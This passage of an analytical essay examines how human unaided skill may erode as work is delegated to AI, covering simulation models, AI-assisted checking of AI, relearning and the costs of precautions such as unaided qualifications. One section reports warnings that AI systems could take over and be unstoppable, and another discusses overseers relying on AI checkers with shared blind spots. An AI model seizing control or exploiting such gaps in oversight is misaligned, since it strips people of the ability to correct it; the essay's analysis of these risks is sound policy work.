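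Their argument doesn't depend on generational turnover. A 55-year-old official who learned to judge benefit claims long before AI can spend her last ten years at work approving whatever the system recommends, because her office gives her only two minutes per case. Keeping people skilled is therefore not enough, since they also need the time and authority to act on what they notice. Turnover makes the change harder to reverse, because her successor may be unable to judge the claims even with an hour for each.

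The argument also includes a cause of skill loss that the projection omits. Once people expect machines to take over a task, firms have less reason to teach it and students less reason to learn it, even before the machines can do it well. A profession could therefore lose newcomers who can work without AI because of what people expect AI to be able to do in ten years.

A 2026 framework in the journal *AI and Ethics* deals directly with generations. *The Generational Long View of AI*, a post by the same author, describes "silent cognitive erosion", in which people and institutions gradually lose the capacity for independent judgement while everything seems to be going well. It also describes "cognitive sustainability", their capacity to preserve and rebuild what they need. The article's abstract calls the framework heuristic and non-predictive. The framework provides terms for discussing the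 problem, but no estimate of how fast erosion happens or evidence that it has begun.

In a computer simulation in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), human institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. In the simulation, urgent crises keep taking staff and money from long-term work until nobody is left who can do it. These dates describe how a set of equations behaves and are not a forecast from observed institutions. They resemble the dates in the projection above, but the resemblance doesn't confirm either set.

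Researchers have measured much narrower effects, mainly that some people who practise with AI perform worse without it minutes, hours or days later. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) build a mathematical model of long-term decline in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, but they state that irreversible decline caused by AI "remains a modeling hypothesis". In their model, AI can also improve people's reasoning.

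### If AI moves faster than generations do

Cohort replacement may be too slow to matter. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would be in charge, as people are now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would have as little effect as one person trying to stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave a similar warning at the same event (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

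If AI took over by 2029, generational turnover would have played almost no part, because more than 80% of the projected workforce would still be people who trained without AI, including everyone over 50. The outcome would depend on how safe the systems were and on what those people had chosen to delegate.

AI could also make unaided expertise irrelevant without taking over. If it became fast and capable enough, even the best people who trained before 2022 could not check its work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI labour may well reach a scale and speed that people cannot closely oversee. More human experts would then make little difference.

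The projection applies only if skilled people can still usefully check AI for decades to come. Christiano's estimates are compatible with that. His forecasts are less simple than this, but if the risk of an AI takeover were 10% in each of the next three years, there would be a 73% chance of reaching the end of 2029 without one. Shorter timelines do change which precautions are worthwhile, because a new training programme would produce few experts by 2030, while regular practice would immediately help people who already have the skill.

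### Overseeing AI with AI's help

People may not need much unaided skill if they can use one AI system to check another. Suppose a batch of work contains 100 errors. An expert working alone misses 40 of them, while a person with no skill who relies on an AI checker misses ten. On these figures, a profession that kept its experts but refused to use AI would provide much worse oversight than one that used AI but had no experts.

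An expert who used the checker would do better still. If she caught 60% of the errors it left, she would miss four.

But the checker may have the same weaknesses as the system it checks, particularly if the two learned from similar data. Suppose it now catches only 30 of the 100 errors. The unskilled person misses the other 70, while the expert catches 60% of them and misses 28. Her skill prevents 42 errors, compared with six in the first case. The skill matters most when the checker fails, and someone without it may not be able to tell that the checker has failed.

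Meng treats shared failures of this kind as the normal case, because many people use the same few systems. In Meng's model, people under strong pressure to produce respond to an AI failure by using more AI, which fixes the immediate problem but leaves them less able to handle the next one. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect that human review of government AI may come to rely on more AI.

Some experimental evidence suggests that help from AI can mislead people who cannot judge it. In a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Meng cites, management consultants who relied heavily on AI did worse than those without it on a problem that the AI of the time could not handle. The consultants had trouble recognising what the AI could not do. AI has improved greatly since then and might well solve that problem now, but it still has limits, and these may be harder to find.

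AI-assisted oversight could therefore greatly reduce the number of skilled people a society needs, but there is no good evidence that it could eliminate the need for them. Measuring how often different AI checkers miss the same errors would help show how much an independent human adds.

### Relearning

Decline is not inevitable, because people can recover skills and societies can revive them. Pilots regain much of their manual proficiency within minutes of practice, and the US Navy brought back celestial navigation. AI could tutor anyone who wanted to learn. Even in Meng's pessimistic model, deliberate practice rebuilds ability and closes the accumulated gaps.

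This approach works well for people whose skills have declined. An experienced doctor who has become careless can practise for a few weeks, and the projection's 3% annual loss is probably reversible for most people. The approach works less well for people who never learned the skills, because they need teachers.

A skill takes longer to revive when fewer people are left to teach it. If each person with the skill could train two others every five years and nobody retired, a profession in which 10% have the skill would reach 30% after five years and 90% after ten. Starting from 1%, it would take twenty years to reach 81%. If nobody had the skill, people would have to learn from books, recordings and AI tutors, which may not convey tacit judgement. Keeping the skill in at least 10% of a profession is therefore more valuable than that group's small contribution to everyday oversight would suggest.

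Recovering a skill also requires somebody to want it back. While AI performs well, a hospital that sends its doctors to relearn unaided diagnosis will treat fewer patients than one that does not. Sahoo argues that institutions will not pay for such retraining because it competes with spending on AI systems that already work. The Navy paid for retraining because it could name a specific threat, the loss of GPS. A major AI failure may make the need for unaided skill just as clear, but relearning would take years, too long to help the people affected.

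### What it would cost to keep unaided skill

A society could try to keep unaided skill in three main ways. It could require newcomers to qualify without AI, pay a small reserve of practitioners to keep working without it, or regularly test everyone without it. The qualification requirement ensures that newcomers learn the skill, regular testing keeps people from losing it, and a reserve does a little of both for a small group.

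The comparison of the precautions uses a hypothetical profession of 40,000 people, with 1,000 newcomers a year, in which the precautions start in 2027. The other assumptions are the same as in the projection, so people who started between 2023 and 2026 count as having no unaided skill. The figures for work lost to the precautions are invented and given in person-years per year.

| Precaution from 2027 | Yearly cost | Effective supply, 2042 | Effective supply, 2062 |
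|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27% | 0% |
| Regular tests for everyone | about 900 | 43% | 0% |
| Paid reserve | about 500 | 31% | 9% |
| Unaided qualification for all newcomers | 1,000 | 59% | 55% |
| Qualification and regular tests | about 1,900 | 83% | 90% |

The tests take each person five days a year, including practice, and stop experienced people from losing any more skill. They do nothing for newcomers, on the assumption that nobody can learn a profession in five days a year. The qualification adds a year to everyone's training, but people then lose 3% of their skill each year. The reserve consists of a tenth of newcomers, who train for the extra year and then work without AI one day a week, getting half as much done that day. The cost given for the reserve is for its full size of 4,000 people.

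Tests of unaided skill are a good way to gain time. Pilots already take them, and a profession could introduce them without waiting to train new people. If examiners set some of the same problems every decade, the results would also form a record, so people in 2050 could compare themselves with people in 2030 without relying on anyone's memory. Soga and Gaston say accurate information about the past is sometimes the only practical remedy for shifting baselines, but they warn that merely providing it often has weak and short-lived effects.

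The reserve costs least and keeps enough people to teach others, but it leaves most places without anyone who has the skill. Yao argues that a community can preserve a few experts and still leave most people with no usable way to get reasons or a remedy. If an AI system wrongly refuses a woman's disability benefit, a specialist in the capital who could spot the mistake is of little help to her. She needs the standing to challenge the decision and a caseworker or lawyer nearby who can understand it.

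Requiring people to qualify without AI preserves more than any other single precaution, but not everyone needs the same qualification. Yao would have schools assess whether students can explain, defend and revise work done with AI, since a polished essay no longer shows that its author understood it. That would be easier than teaching every student to do everything alone, and it resembles STOC's requirement that authors explain their papers. Researchers could fairly easily test whether people who can explain a piece of work can also find its hidden errors, by planting errors in work that students had just explained well.

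All these losses would grow as AI improved. If AI made a working day ten times as productive, a day without it would produce only a tenth as much. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value people give up under a restriction, the greater their incentive to get round it, and that countries that restrict AI may lose ground to those that do not. They therefore see limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, useful while people work out how to keep institutions responsive to human interests.

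Governments could make it cheaper for individual employers to keep people in practice. Meng proposes a tax on AI use that rises with a society's dependence, arguing that each user adds to a shared risk and pressures competitors to use AI too. The tax would fall on AI that replaces people's reasoning and spare AI that tutors them, but the same chatbot can do both in one conversation, and nobody yet has a measure of national dependence on which to base the rate. Sahoo suggests budgets that politicians cannot divert in a crisis and a rule that people must deliberate over certain major decisions themselves. Sahoo admits that such deliberation would be slow and sometimes wasteful, but it would give people regular practice.

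Qualifications and tests also need examiners who can recognise good unaided work. In the projection, every senior member of the profession could do this in 2040, at least after some practice. By 2062 only those who had come through an unaided qualification or a reserve could do it, so a profession that wanted either would have to start while its older members could still serve as examiners.
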